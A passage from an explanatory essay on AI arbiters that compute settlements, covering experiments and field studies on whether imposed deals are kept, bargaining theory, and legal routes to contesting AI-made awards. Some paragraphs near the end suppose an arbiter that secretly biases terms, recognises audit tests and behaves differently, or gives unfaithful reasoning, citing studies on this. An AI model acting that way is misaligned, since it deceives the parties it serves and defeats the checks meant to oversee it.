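|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Supporters cooperated much more when their group had voted for the fine than when the computer had imposed it. Opponents behaved the same in both cases in that round, but for a few rounds afterwards they too cooperated more if the group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters. In groups without a fine, cooperation did not clearly depend on whether the group or the computer had decided. Overall, the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it, and by 36 points among a similar mix of supporters and opponents when the computer did.

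The supporters who had the fine imposed by the computer got the rule they had voted for, yet they cooperated less than supporters whose votes had counted. Their position was much like that of a B who gets the terms B would have agreed to.

One explanation is that players learn from a successful vote that others in their group want to cooperate. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran sessions with 148 more students and told some groups that at least two members had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine on these groups, 62.5 per cent of supporters cooperated, still well below 82 per cent. The researchers attribute only about a fifth of the effect to this information.

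They also compared groups whose votes had tied, where chance alone decided what happened next. Cooperation over the last ten rounds was 52 per cent with a chosen fine and 44 per cent with an imposed one, but with only 11 such groups, the difference could easily be luck.

An arbiter might do better than the computer, which imposed the fine at random, not based on any estimate of what people wanted, and did so after they had voted. Some of the gap may reflect people's annoyance at having their votes ignored, which an arbiter could avoid by not holding a vote it might override.

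### A task where choosing made no difference

In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) reanalysed the data with a method that doesn't require knowing how people in the imposed groups voted. Across both sets of sessions, 80 per cent of supporters and 40 per cent of opponents cooperated when a vote had brought in the fine. Supporters made up 53 per cent of all voters, so a representative mix would have cooperated 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent under an imposed fine. The 13-point gap has a p-value of 0.04, or 0.07 without the extra sessions, so the evidence is moderate. It also comes from the original students rather than an independent replication.

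The same researchers then ran a new experiment and found no clear effect. They had 216 students at the University of York add up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, with the internet available as a distraction. The pay was either a flat £8 or 25p per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on the pay scheme, while the computer chose it for the others.

Students whose groups had voted for payment by results gave 6.8 more correct answers than students who had it imposed by the computer. But students who wanted to be paid by results did better under that scheme, and the groups that chose it had more of these students. After the researchers corrected for this, the difference fell to 3.5 answers, which could be due to chance.

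Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that choosing a rule may matter only when each person's best move depends on what the others will do. A student adding up numbers had no reason to care whether the others were working. But a player facing the fine had to be nearly certain that the other would cooperate, and having chosen the fine together may have provided some of that confidence. If so, negotiating should help most when each party performs only as long as it expects the other to, as when two firms share a laboratory, and least when one party owes the other money.

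### Small debts in Maine

Yet people who owe money also seem to pay more reliably when they have agreed to the amount. McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, studied disputes over sums of up to \$800 in six courts in Maine. In some cases a mediator helped the parties reach an agreement but could not impose one. In others a judge decided, sometimes after mediation had failed. A few pairs settled on their own while waiting. The researchers asked whether defendants had paid, and followed up unpaid cases 6 to 18 months after the court date. The table covers the 316 cases in which the defendant ended up owing something.

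| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid in part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a mediator | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Agreement without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judge's decision after failed mediation | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Judge's decision without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

The second row doesn't fit well with the view that negotiating makes people keep their deals. Defendants who had bargained for themselves paid in full only slightly more often than those who had received a judge's order, though far fewer paid nothing. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 29 cases. The researchers also counted some debts as partly paid because the last instalment wasn't due yet.

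Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the people in mediation may have been more cooperative to begin with. The study contains some evidence against this. In about 41 per cent of cases, the parties had no choice of process or thought they had none. Among defendants who reached an agreement in mediation, 78 per cent of those sent by the court paid in full, compared with 82 per cent of those who had chosen it.

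Payment rates are still higher after mediation when failed mediations are included, which matters because those cases may have involved the most stubborn people. Of all 150 defendants who tried mediation and ended up owing money, whether or not they settled, 76 per cent paid in full, compared with 44.5 per cent of those who went straight to a judge. Among individuals alone, who pay less reliably than businesses, the figures are 68 and 36 per cent.

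A more difficult objection, from Neil Vidmar, is that a defendant who admits owing \$200 of a \$500 claim is likely both to settle and to pay the \$200, whatever the process. Vidmar (1984), in *The Small Claims Court*, used data from Ontario to argue that this admitted liability accounted for much of mediation's apparent success. McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, reanalysed some of his data and concluded that the process was the stronger predictor of payment. Vidmar (1987), in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion about case outcomes. Neither side could settle the argument because the cases had not been randomly assigned to a process.

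The terms differed too. Mediated settlements averaged 55 per cent of the original claim, while judges awarded 80 per cent. More than a third of agreements included payment on the spot, compared with 9 per cent of judges' decisions. In 14 cases the plaintiff also had to do something, such as repair a faulty swimming pool, and all 14 defendants paid in full.

An arbiter could copy all of these terms without consulting anyone. When McEwen and Maiman adjusted for them, and for the type of defendant, people who had agreed to a settlement were still about 11 percentage points more likely to pay at least something. But among those who paid something, having agreed no longer had a clear effect on whether they paid in full.

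Later results from the Boston area fit this weaker conclusion. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (Wissler, 1995) found that 62 per cent of defendants paid in full after mediation and 60 per cent after a trial. At least some payment came from 82 per cent of mediated defendants and 69 per cent of those who went to trial, but that difference could be due to chance. Mediated defendants felt no more obliged to pay than those who went to trial. *District Court, Small Claims Division Mediation in Michigan* (Donohue and Atkin, 2004) found a larger gap in a survey of 600 plaintiffs. Defendants paid in full or in part in 79 per cent of mediated cases and 56 per cent of the rest.

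Easier enforcement can have much the same effect as consent. Maine's courts briefly used an automatic procedure to help winners collect what they were owed, and McEwen and Maiman (1988), in *Coercion and Consent*, found that it affected payment about as much as mediation did. The courts dropped it because it was costly to administer, but an AI arbiter with access to both parties' bank accounts could move the money at almost no cost. B's willingness to keep the deal would then matter only for things no one can take from an account, such as effort, honesty or help.

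### Being heard

Mediation also lets people explain themselves, and psychologists have found that this matters even when it can't affect the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave students a work target for a scheduling task. They asked some students for their opinions before setting the target, asked others only after announcing a target that could no longer be changed, and didn't ask a third group. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who had no say.

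People may not need to speak to see a procedure as fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but whether they used it did not. The litigants Wissler studied rated the process higher when it was thorough and open and let them tell their side of the story. These features were more closely related to their ratings than control over the outcome was.

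People may think a settlement is fair and still not keep it. In Maine, defendants who considered the outcome fair were more likely to pay something, but people may also decide that a debt is fair because they can afford to pay it.

If the link is causal, an arbiter could get part of the benefit of negotiation by listening to B before announcing 60/40. It could also get some of the benefit dishonestly, by deciding the terms first and then asking for B's views. B might feel better about the result and pay more reliably, even though nothing B said affected the terms.

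### Decisions made by a machine

People may react differently to an arbiter's decisions than to a judge's. In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan let people choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute money among them. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm, but participants rated human decisions more highly. Their ratings depended mainly on their own gains and their ideas of fairness, and they reacted especially badly to decisions that fitted no recognisable idea of fairness. This suggests that B would accept an unfavourable split more readily if the arbiter could name the rule behind it.

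Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal came closer to comparing computed and negotiated deals in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017). They studied algorithms that divide things among people in ways that can be mathematically proved fair. In their first study, about a third of participants thought the results were less than fair, often because the algorithm ignored things they cared about, such as generosity towards others in the group. In a second experiment, people rated the algorithm's divisions as less fair than those reached by discussion, though this depended on their knowledge of programming and their power within the group.

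Older work on the ultimatum game gives some reason to expect the opposite. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount found that people would accept less when a random device set the split than when a person who stood to gain set it. B may angrily refuse an insultingly low offer from A but accept the same figure from an arbiter with nothing to gain. The arbiter's advantage would disappear if B suspected that A had influenced the arbiter.

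All three studies measured what people preferred, thought fair or would accept. None tested whether people kept to the terms weeks later, when they would benefit from breaking them.

### How to test the difference

A better experiment would compare negotiated deals with identical ones from an AI. Researchers could pay pairs of strangers to run a small joint project for two months, and give each person private information about what different deals would be worth to them. Everyone would first mark the deals they would accept on a short list. The researchers would then randomly assign each pair to one of four groups:

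1. The pair negotiates its own deal.
2. An AI gives the pair a deal that an earlier pair with the same private information had negotiated, which is an honest form of prediction from past behaviour.
3. The AI does the same, but first listens to what each person has to say.
4. The AI proposes such a deal, and either person can refuse it.

Halfway through, one member of each pair would get a chance to earn more by breaking the deal. The researchers would compare only pairs in which both people had marked their eventual deal as acceptable. Some selection would remain, because the most stubborn pairs in the first and fourth groups would end up with no deal.

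The researchers would need around 225 usable pairs per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if people kept 50 per cent of imposed deals and 63 per cent of negotiated ones. That gap is about as large as the one in the re-analysed voting experiment.

If pairs who could refuse the AI's terms kept them as often as pairs who negotiated kept theirs, an arbiter would need the parties to accept the terms but not to negotiate them. If pairs who were never asked to accept the terms kept them just as often, there would be no need to negotiate in order to get people to keep a deal, at least between strangers with modest sums at stake.

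## Will a computed settlement last if the parties keep power of their own?

A company can take its business elsewhere, and a state can go back to war. Principals like these have retained power, meaning they can still leave, obstruct or retaliate after a settlement. Two strangers sharing a small project have less of it, because they can do little more than cheat each other. If nobody can stop the parties from using retained power, a settlement lasts only while each of them prefers keeping it to breaking it. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing.

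### When terms hold without a judge

Suppose A and B share 100 every year, and an arbiter has used Nash's rule to set the split at 60/40. A could get 20 a year elsewhere and B nothing, so both stay. Then a new buyer raises A's outside option to 65. A would now gain 5 a year by leaving, while B would rather concede something than lose everything. If they apply Nash's rule again, A gets 65 plus half of the remaining 35, so A ends up with 82.5 and B with 17.5. In Binmore and colleagues' analysis, B has to offer only enough to keep A from leaving, so the new split is about 65/35. The 60/40 split was correct when the arbiter computed it, but it changes under either approach.

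The deal can break before A's outside option reaches 60. Suppose either party could seize the whole 100 in any year, after which cooperation would end and both would fall back on their outside options. Let δ be the value today of 1 received next year. A keeps the original deal if

60 ≥ (1 − δ) × 100 + δ × 20.

The left side is A's average payoff from staying, and the right side is its average payoff from taking 100 once and 20 a year afterwards. A stays if δ is at least 0.5. B gets only 40 from the deal and would get nothing after breaking it, so B needs a δ of at least 0.6. If A's outside option rises to 50, A's threshold rises to 0.8. A would still earn more each year inside the deal than outside it, but would now break it if moderately impatient.

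Agreements on a common standard largely enforce themselves. But Torges argues that even then, if the parties meet repeatedly, one of them may accept a bad round or two in the hope of pushing the other towards the standard it prefers.

### When several parties can leave together

With three or more parties, a group may leave a settlement even if none of its members would leave alone. Suppose A, B and C can produce 100 together, A and B can produce 80 without C, and no other group can produce anything. Each would get nothing alone, so Nash's rule for three parties gives each 33.3. But A and B could drop C and take 40 each.

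In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group would gain by rejecting. In this example, it consists of the divisions that give A and B at least 80 in total, such as 40/40/20. An arbiter that considers only what each party could get alone will overlook what A and B could get together.

Sometimes the core is empty. If any two of the three could produce 80, every pair would need at least 80 to stay. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 240, which counts each party twice, so the three parties would need at least 120, and there is only 100. If A and B leave with 40 each, C can offer A 45 and keep 35, and then B can outbid C. An arbiter can still name a fair division, but some pair will always gain by abandoning it. Human negotiators would face the same difficulty. An arbiter serving ten states could check the thousand or so coalitions they might form, which diplomats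 would struggle to do.

### Promises that a rising power cannot make

Fearon counted commitment problems as one of the two main obstacles to peace, and Powell traced several kinds of them to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose two states dispute territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. The winner of a war would hold the territory for the rest of the two years, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. One state is declining, with a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year.

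Fighting now is worth 130 to the declining state (70 per cent of 200, minus 10) and 50 to the rising one. Both would do better under a settlement that gave the declining state 100 this year and 40 next year, since they would get 140 and 60. But next year the rising state could expect 80 from a war, so it would hand over 20 at most. The declining state can therefore count on no more than 120 from peace, so it attacks now.

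Neither state has private information in this example. An arbiter that knew every figure could compute the 140/60 settlement. The rising state would have good reason to sign it, but also to break it a year later. The arbiter would do better to look for terms that slow the shift in power, such as arms limits with inspections, provided both states would keep to them.

### Contracts that everyone expects to reopen

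In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore observed that parties can't describe everything that might happen in terms a court could later check, so they leave gaps and revise the terms as they learn more. The parties can also agree to cancel the contract at any time. Hart and Moore showed that this freedom limits what the original contract can achieve, especially when someone has to invest before the trade takes place.

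Suppose A could spend 30 on equipment that would raise next year's total from 100 to 150. A would do it if the contract let A keep the extra 50. But if a court can't tell how much of the total comes from the equipment, the contract can't mention that amount. Once A has spent the money, B can refuse to cooperate without a fresh split. With the original outside options, Nash's rule gives A 85 and B 65, so A has spent 30 to gain 25. A foresees this and doesn't buy the equipment, and together they miss out on a net gain of 20.

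A and B might try to prevent renegotiation by adding a clause that requires each to give 25 to charity if either demands new terms. But when B does demand new terms, neither wants to donate, so they agree to cancel the clause. A threat of shared loss doesn't deter anyone if everyone expects the parties to cancel it. Maskin and Moore's *Implementation and Renegotiation* (1999) studies which outcomes a mechanism can achieve when the parties will renegotiate any wasteful result it prescribes. A penalty that B pays to A is harder to cancel, since A would not waive it for nothing, but someone has to be able to collect it.

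A capable arbiter could reduce the first of these problems. It might measure what the equipment contributed when a court could not, and it could write terms for thousands of contingencies that no lawyer would have time to draft. It could also refuse to cancel the charity clause when both parties asked. But it would then be holding A and B to a deal that neither still wants, on the ground that they would once have wanted to be held to it.

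### Bets inside a joint policy

A settlement can also become harder to keep because events prove one party right. Critch (2017) asked in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* how a machine should treat two owners who hold different beliefs, and Critch and Russell (2017) developed the result in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

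A robot that always cuts the cake in half gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Both would expect more from a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, since each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. A robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests could not match this. It would cut the cake in half if the weights were roughly equal, and give the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour if they were very unequal.

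Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs. They proved that such a policy must shift its weights over time. Each principal's weight grows or shrinks according to how probable that principal thought the events that then occurred:

A's new weight : B's new weight = (A's old weight × A's probability) : (B's old weight × B's probability).

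Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.1. If the event happens, multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If they assign the same probabilities to a second event and it also happens, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01. The policy has in effect settled a bet between them, and B has lost almost all its influence.

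Bob is happy with this policy before anyone sees the cake. When it turns out to be red, he gets nothing, but he would get 20 if he could force an even split. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the principals still uphold it after its bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some active control over the system, which is the usual case for companies and states. Critch adds that the theorem does not account for outside options, so a policy that serves one party and disregards the other still counts as Pareto-optimal.

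The power the parties keep limits how large a bet they can rely on. Suppose the robot could also cut the cake into quarters, with one quarter worth 10 and three quarters worth 25. If the loser could make enough trouble to secure something worth 10, the robot would have to leave the loser a quarter. Each party would then expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10, or 23.5, which is more than an even split would give them but less than 27. An arbiter that ignored the loser's power would promise them 27 but be unable to deliver it.

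### Peace made under outside pressure

No one has yet observed powerful states living under terms that an AI computed for them. The closest evidence comes from wars that ended because outsiders pressed the combatants to stop. *Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen, 2005) found that such "unnatural" ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently favored one side, which made the right terms easier to see. The paper concludes that getting the terms right may matter more than the penalties and rewards written into an agreement, because a side that expects better terms from another war has a reason to start one.

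This explanation is a bigger problem for an arbiter that aims for fairness than for one that forecasts. In the earlier example, where A had three quarters of the bargaining power, the forecast was 80/20 and the even-handed split was 60/40. An arbiter that imposed 60/40 would leave A believing it could do better by reopening the dispute. Imposing 80/20 would remove that motive but leave B with 20 instead of 40.

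The effect of outside pressure on a settlement seems to depend on the form it takes. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) found that, for ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001, diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina argues that all pressure leaves at least one side dissatisfied, but that side will seek new terms by talking only if the pressure makes another war too damaging. An arbiter that only announced a settlement would be applying something closer to diplomatic pressure than to military pressure.

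Mediators can also sustain a deal temporarily. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) found that in international crises from 1918 to 2001, manipulation, the most forceful of three mediation styles, had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement. But in *Agreement without peace*, Beardsley (2008) argued that mediation creates artificial incentives, so as the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, their agreement can prove less durable than one they would have reached without help.

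Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, challenged the claim that forceful mediation causes instability later, arguing that the theories behind it either don't imply this or depend on unrealistic assumptions. They also disputed how durability should be measured. Suppose a mediated peace has a 5 per cent chance of collapse in its first year and 10 per cent in each later year, while an unmediated one has a 30 per cent chance at first and 8 per cent later. The mediated peace is riskier from the second year on, yet after ten years 37 per cent of the mediated settlements would still be standing, compared with 33 per cent of the others. For people living under a settlement, that survival rate matters more than the yearly risk. Beardsley (2021), in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, replied that looking at survival does make the policy choice clearer, and accepted that lighter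 mediation did less for stability than his original analysis had suggested, but maintained that the changing yearly risk is still the right test of the theory.

In *Words of War*, Min examined 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found 43 per cent fewer active battles during talks that the belligerents had organised themselves, and 6 per cent fewer during talks that outsiders had brought about. This fits Min's view that talks are more often sincere when the belligerents organise them. The figures cover only fighting during the talks, so they don't show how long any resulting peace lasted.

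Guarantees from outsiders can matter even more than initiative. Walter (1997) reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that between 1940 and 1990, combatants ended 55 per cent of wars between states through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Civil-war negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did. Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024) found that civil-war agreements were more likely to last when international mediators both designed them and helped carry them out. The evidence on imposed peace is therefore mixed, and is least favourable to an arbiter that sets terms and then leaves.

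All these comparisons suffer from selection, since outsiders choose which wars to get involved in. Suppose 90 per cent of ceasefires hold after easy wars and 50 per cent after hard ones, whatever outsiders do. If four fifths of the wars with outside pressure are hard, and only a fifth of the rest are, 58 per cent of the pressured ceasefires will hold and 82 per cent of the others. Pressure would have caused none of that 24-point gap. Pechenkina tried to correct for selection by matching each pressured ceasefire with a similar one, and the results held, but matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Rohner, who reviewed the research on mediation and peace agreements, concluded that a causal effect of mediation has been difficult to establish.

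### Updating the terms or enforcing them

An arbiter could recompute the settlement whenever power shifts. When A's outside option reaches 65, the arbiter announces 82.5/17.5 and nobody leaves. But the parties will see that more power brings a larger share. Suppose either can spend 10 a year to add 30 to its outside option. If only A does so, the outside options are 50 and 0, the new split is 75/25, and A is 5 better off after the expense. B then has a reason to do the same, which makes this an arms race when the outside option is an army. B's spending raises its outside option to 30 and restores the split to 60/40. Both are now 10 a year poorer, and neither will ever use the alternatives they paid for.

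Smaller adjustments would weaken the incentive. The arbiter could keep the terms fixed until a party would otherwise leave, then change them just enough to keep that party in. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall derived a rule like this for wages in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988). Under it, A gains nothing by raising its outside option to 50, because it already gets 60. If A raises its outside option to 65, it gets 65 instead of 82.5. A party still gains if it can raise its outside option above its present share, and the rule depends on A not holding out for more than 65.

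The arbiter could instead enforce the original terms. It might take a deposit of 10 from A and pay it to B if A leaves. Leaving would then be worth only 55 to A in the first year, so A would stay for at least that year. A larger deposit would keep A in the settlement after a larger shift, and an arbiter that controlled all of A's assets could ignore A's outside option. Such an arbiter could also make the rising state keep its promise, so that the two states got 140 and 60 instead of a war. But A would then have no power of its own, and an arbiter able to hold A to 60 could also hold it to 30. How serious that danger is depends on who controls the arbiter.

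### What is special about a computed deal

Negotiated settlements face the same pressures. A's new buyer would also have upset a 60/40 split that A and B had negotiated themselves, and states break treaties they drafted. In one respect computation is safer, because power can shift while the parties negotiate, and an arbiter that finished in an hour would leave no time for that. Min studied 143 rounds of talks that failed to end a war and found that the fighting afterwards tended to move in favour of the side that had been attacked, which could use the pause to mobilise.

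A computed settlement can still collapse on its first day, though. Suppose A's outside option was worth 65 all along, but the arbiter thought it was worth 20 and imposed a settlement giving A 60. A would have rejected that offer in a negotiation, and now leaves at once. Letting parties refuse therefore filters out many deals that would collapse immediately. Yuen similarly argues that in civil wars, consent to peacekeeping may not reveal whether belligerents are insincere or merely distrustful, but it helps to show which ceasefires are precarious. An arbiter that never asks for consent doesn't get that warning.

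A computed settlement is also weaker if it contains bets the parties don't know about. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had talked to Alice, he might have learned that she had seen the baker buying red colouring, and he would have dropped the bet. An arbiter that works from Alice's and Bob's separate files, without telling either what the other thinks, can commit Bob to a gamble he would not have accepted and will discover only when he loses. Critch and Russell suggest making such bets explicit, which an arbiter could do by telling Bob in advance what he would get if the cake were red.

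Parties to a computed settlement may also be worse at judging each other's later demands. If A and B negotiated the original split, B has seen the letter offering A 20, so when A reports a new offer of 65, B knows why it matters and can ask for proof. If B was told only "60/40", an honest request to revise the terms looks much like an attempt to take more from B. The arbiter could publish the figures it used, though the parties would lose some privacy.

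Finally, a party that does badly this time needs a reason to stay for the next round. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that in a democracy this reason is the prospect of negotiating again and doing better. Its example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, patients and donor families argued over its rules for ten years before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. The essay attributes the compromise to their long acquaintance. The case has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a rule computed in an afternoon would have lasted as well. It may also be a poor guide to settlements between states, which keep their armies and can leave more easily than patients can leave the transplant system.

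## How could a party contest a settlement computed by an AI?

In a negotiation, B can turn down an offer of 35 just because it seems too low. B gives up that option by agreeing in advance to accept whatever an arbiter decides, unless the agreement gives B the right to reject the terms before they take effect. Without that right, B has to persuade someone that the arbiter made a mistake to get out of a bad settlement.

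### What B would have to prove

Suppose the arbiter gives A 70 out of 100 because it recorded A's outside option as 40 instead of the true 20. B has never seen A's file, but if B knows the arbiter uses Nash's rule, B can work backwards from the 70 to the 40 and demand proof. An independent examiner could check A's documents without showing them to B. B can't work backwards from the result of a simulated negotiation in this way, because many combinations of facts could have led to 70/30.

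Even if the arbiter has the facts right, its model of B might overstate how desperate B is to settle. B's own word is weak evidence, since anyone in B's position would claim to be tougher. B's past behaviour is better evidence. If B can produce 20 past offers that the arbiter has never seen, an examiner can check how often the model predicts whether B accepted or rejected them. If it gets 10 right, it is doing no better than a coin toss. B shouldn't be allowed to pick the offers alone, and someone facing their first dispute may have none to show. The arbiter's model of A affects the terms just as much, and B has no way to test it.

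B might also object to the bargaining rule. In the earlier example where B disliked risk, Nash's rule gave B 33.3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave B 38.2. If the contract names one rule and the arbiter used the other, B can prove the error with only the contract and some arithmetic. If the contract just calls for a "fair" settlement, no evidence can show that either rule is wrong, so the parties should choose the rule before the arbiter starts.

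Mistakes in the calculation are the easiest to prove, at least when the arbiter uses a formula. An examiner can repeat a simulated negotiation exactly only with the same model version, inputs and random numbers, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the operator has replaced the model and kept no copies, the contesting party can't repeat the negotiation.

Disloyalty is the hardest to prove. Suppose the arbiter gives companies like A an extra 2 in every dispute, and that its settlements also vary for legitimate reasons, with a standard deviation of 10. An investigator would need about 200 settlements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias. B has only its own, and the others are probably confidential. But B could ask an examiner to swap the names on the two files and run the case again, a test that no human judge could take. If the terms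 don't swap too, the names are affecting the result. An examiner could easily repeat this hundreds of times, though a capable arbiter might recognise the test and treat it differently from a real case.

### Can B rely on the arbiter's explanation?

B would probably start by asking the arbiter for its reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how far such reasons can be trusted. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

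Both models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without any written working. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. An arbiter's written reasoning may therefore be decent evidence of how it did a long calculation, but it is poor evidence that the arbiter wasn't biased, because it could add 2 to A's share without writing out any steps. B should use the explanation as a list of claims to check.

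### Rights under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

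These rights belong to people, not to companies or states. They also don't apply if a human really makes the decision, although a token signature may not be enough. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. Article 22(3) doesn't specify what the human has to examine or when the decision must change.

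Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include helping an arbitral tribunal apply the law to the facts. But Article 86 gives B no right to a new decision, and a dispute over a price may not affect B's fundamental rights.

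Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a later amending law has left its status unclear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for this category of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission's proposal applied the delay to the first three sections of Chapter III, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under that wording its date did not change. But Chapter III contains the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so if B asks for an explanation before December 2027, the operator can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

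### Setting aside an award

If A and B have agreed to arbitration, B's main remedy is to ask a court to set the award aside. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can do this if someone obtained the award by corruption or fraud, or if the arbitrator was evidently partial, committed misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, or exceeded their powers. It can also correct an evident miscalculation. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties can't add to these grounds by contract.

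Courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). He doubts that a made-up citation would be enough on its own to overturn an award. So B has a remedy for bad arithmetic and, with proof, for disloyalty, but usually not if the AI got A's outside option wrong or modeled B poorly.

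Under the New York Convention, courts abroad can refuse to enforce an award but can't set it aside. One ground for refusal, Article V(1)(d), applies when the procedure was not the one the parties agreed on. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* argues that this ground probably applies if an AI, and not the arbitrators, produced the essential reasoning. That would help B resist an award if a human arbitrator had secretly used a chatbot to produce that reasoning. But if A and B had chosen an AI arbiter, having it decide would be the procedure they agreed on, and B would have to find another ground, such as public policy.

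### Two awards challenged over AI

In April 2025, John LaPaglia, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve, brought the first prominent American challenge of this kind, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. According to Sarah Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports that LaPaglia's evidence also included remarks the arbitrator allegedly made about using AI to write articles and wanting to finish quickly because he was going to the Galápagos Islands.

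In December 2025, a federal court in California dismissed the petition because it raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute was below the \$75,000 that the court needed to hear it on other grounds. The court therefore didn't consider whether the arbitrator had outsourced his decision to AI, or whether that would have invalidated the award.

In Canada, Quebec's Superior Court went further and annulled an arbitration award on 22 April 2026. An association of housing providers and one of its members had claimed C\$1.225 million from a Quebec health authority, and the arbitrator had rejected the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. The losing side couldn't find the authorities cited in the award. According to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*, the award relied on an untraceable article, four court decisions that did not exist and a real one that was irrelevant.

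Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) reports that the judge refused to intervene over an error of law but annulled the award for a breach of the agreed procedure, because parties who choose an arbitrator for his expertise can expect him to use it himself. Someone commenting under the arbitrator's name below the article maintains that the arbitrator wrote the whole award alone and added the references afterwards. The claimants won a new arbitration, but they could lose it over the same deadline.

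They could prove their case only because the AI had made mistakes that anyone could check. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how a party could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors. As models invent fewer citations, B will find this ground harder to prove, even if arbitrators rely on AI more.

### An AI arbitrator in use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, and the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past awards. Both parties have to opt in. They exchange written submissions, and the AI summarises each side's case and lets the parties correct the summaries. It picks a human arbitrator, whom either party can reject, and drafts an award. The human arbitrator can approve,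 edit or rewrite the draft before issuing it.

Parties using the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator can contest the facts before the decision, but not the reasoning. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* confirms that they never see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator changed it. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) says they don't see the AI's analysis of the issues either, though the association's current *AI Arbitrator* page describes a case analysis that they can "validate or edit".

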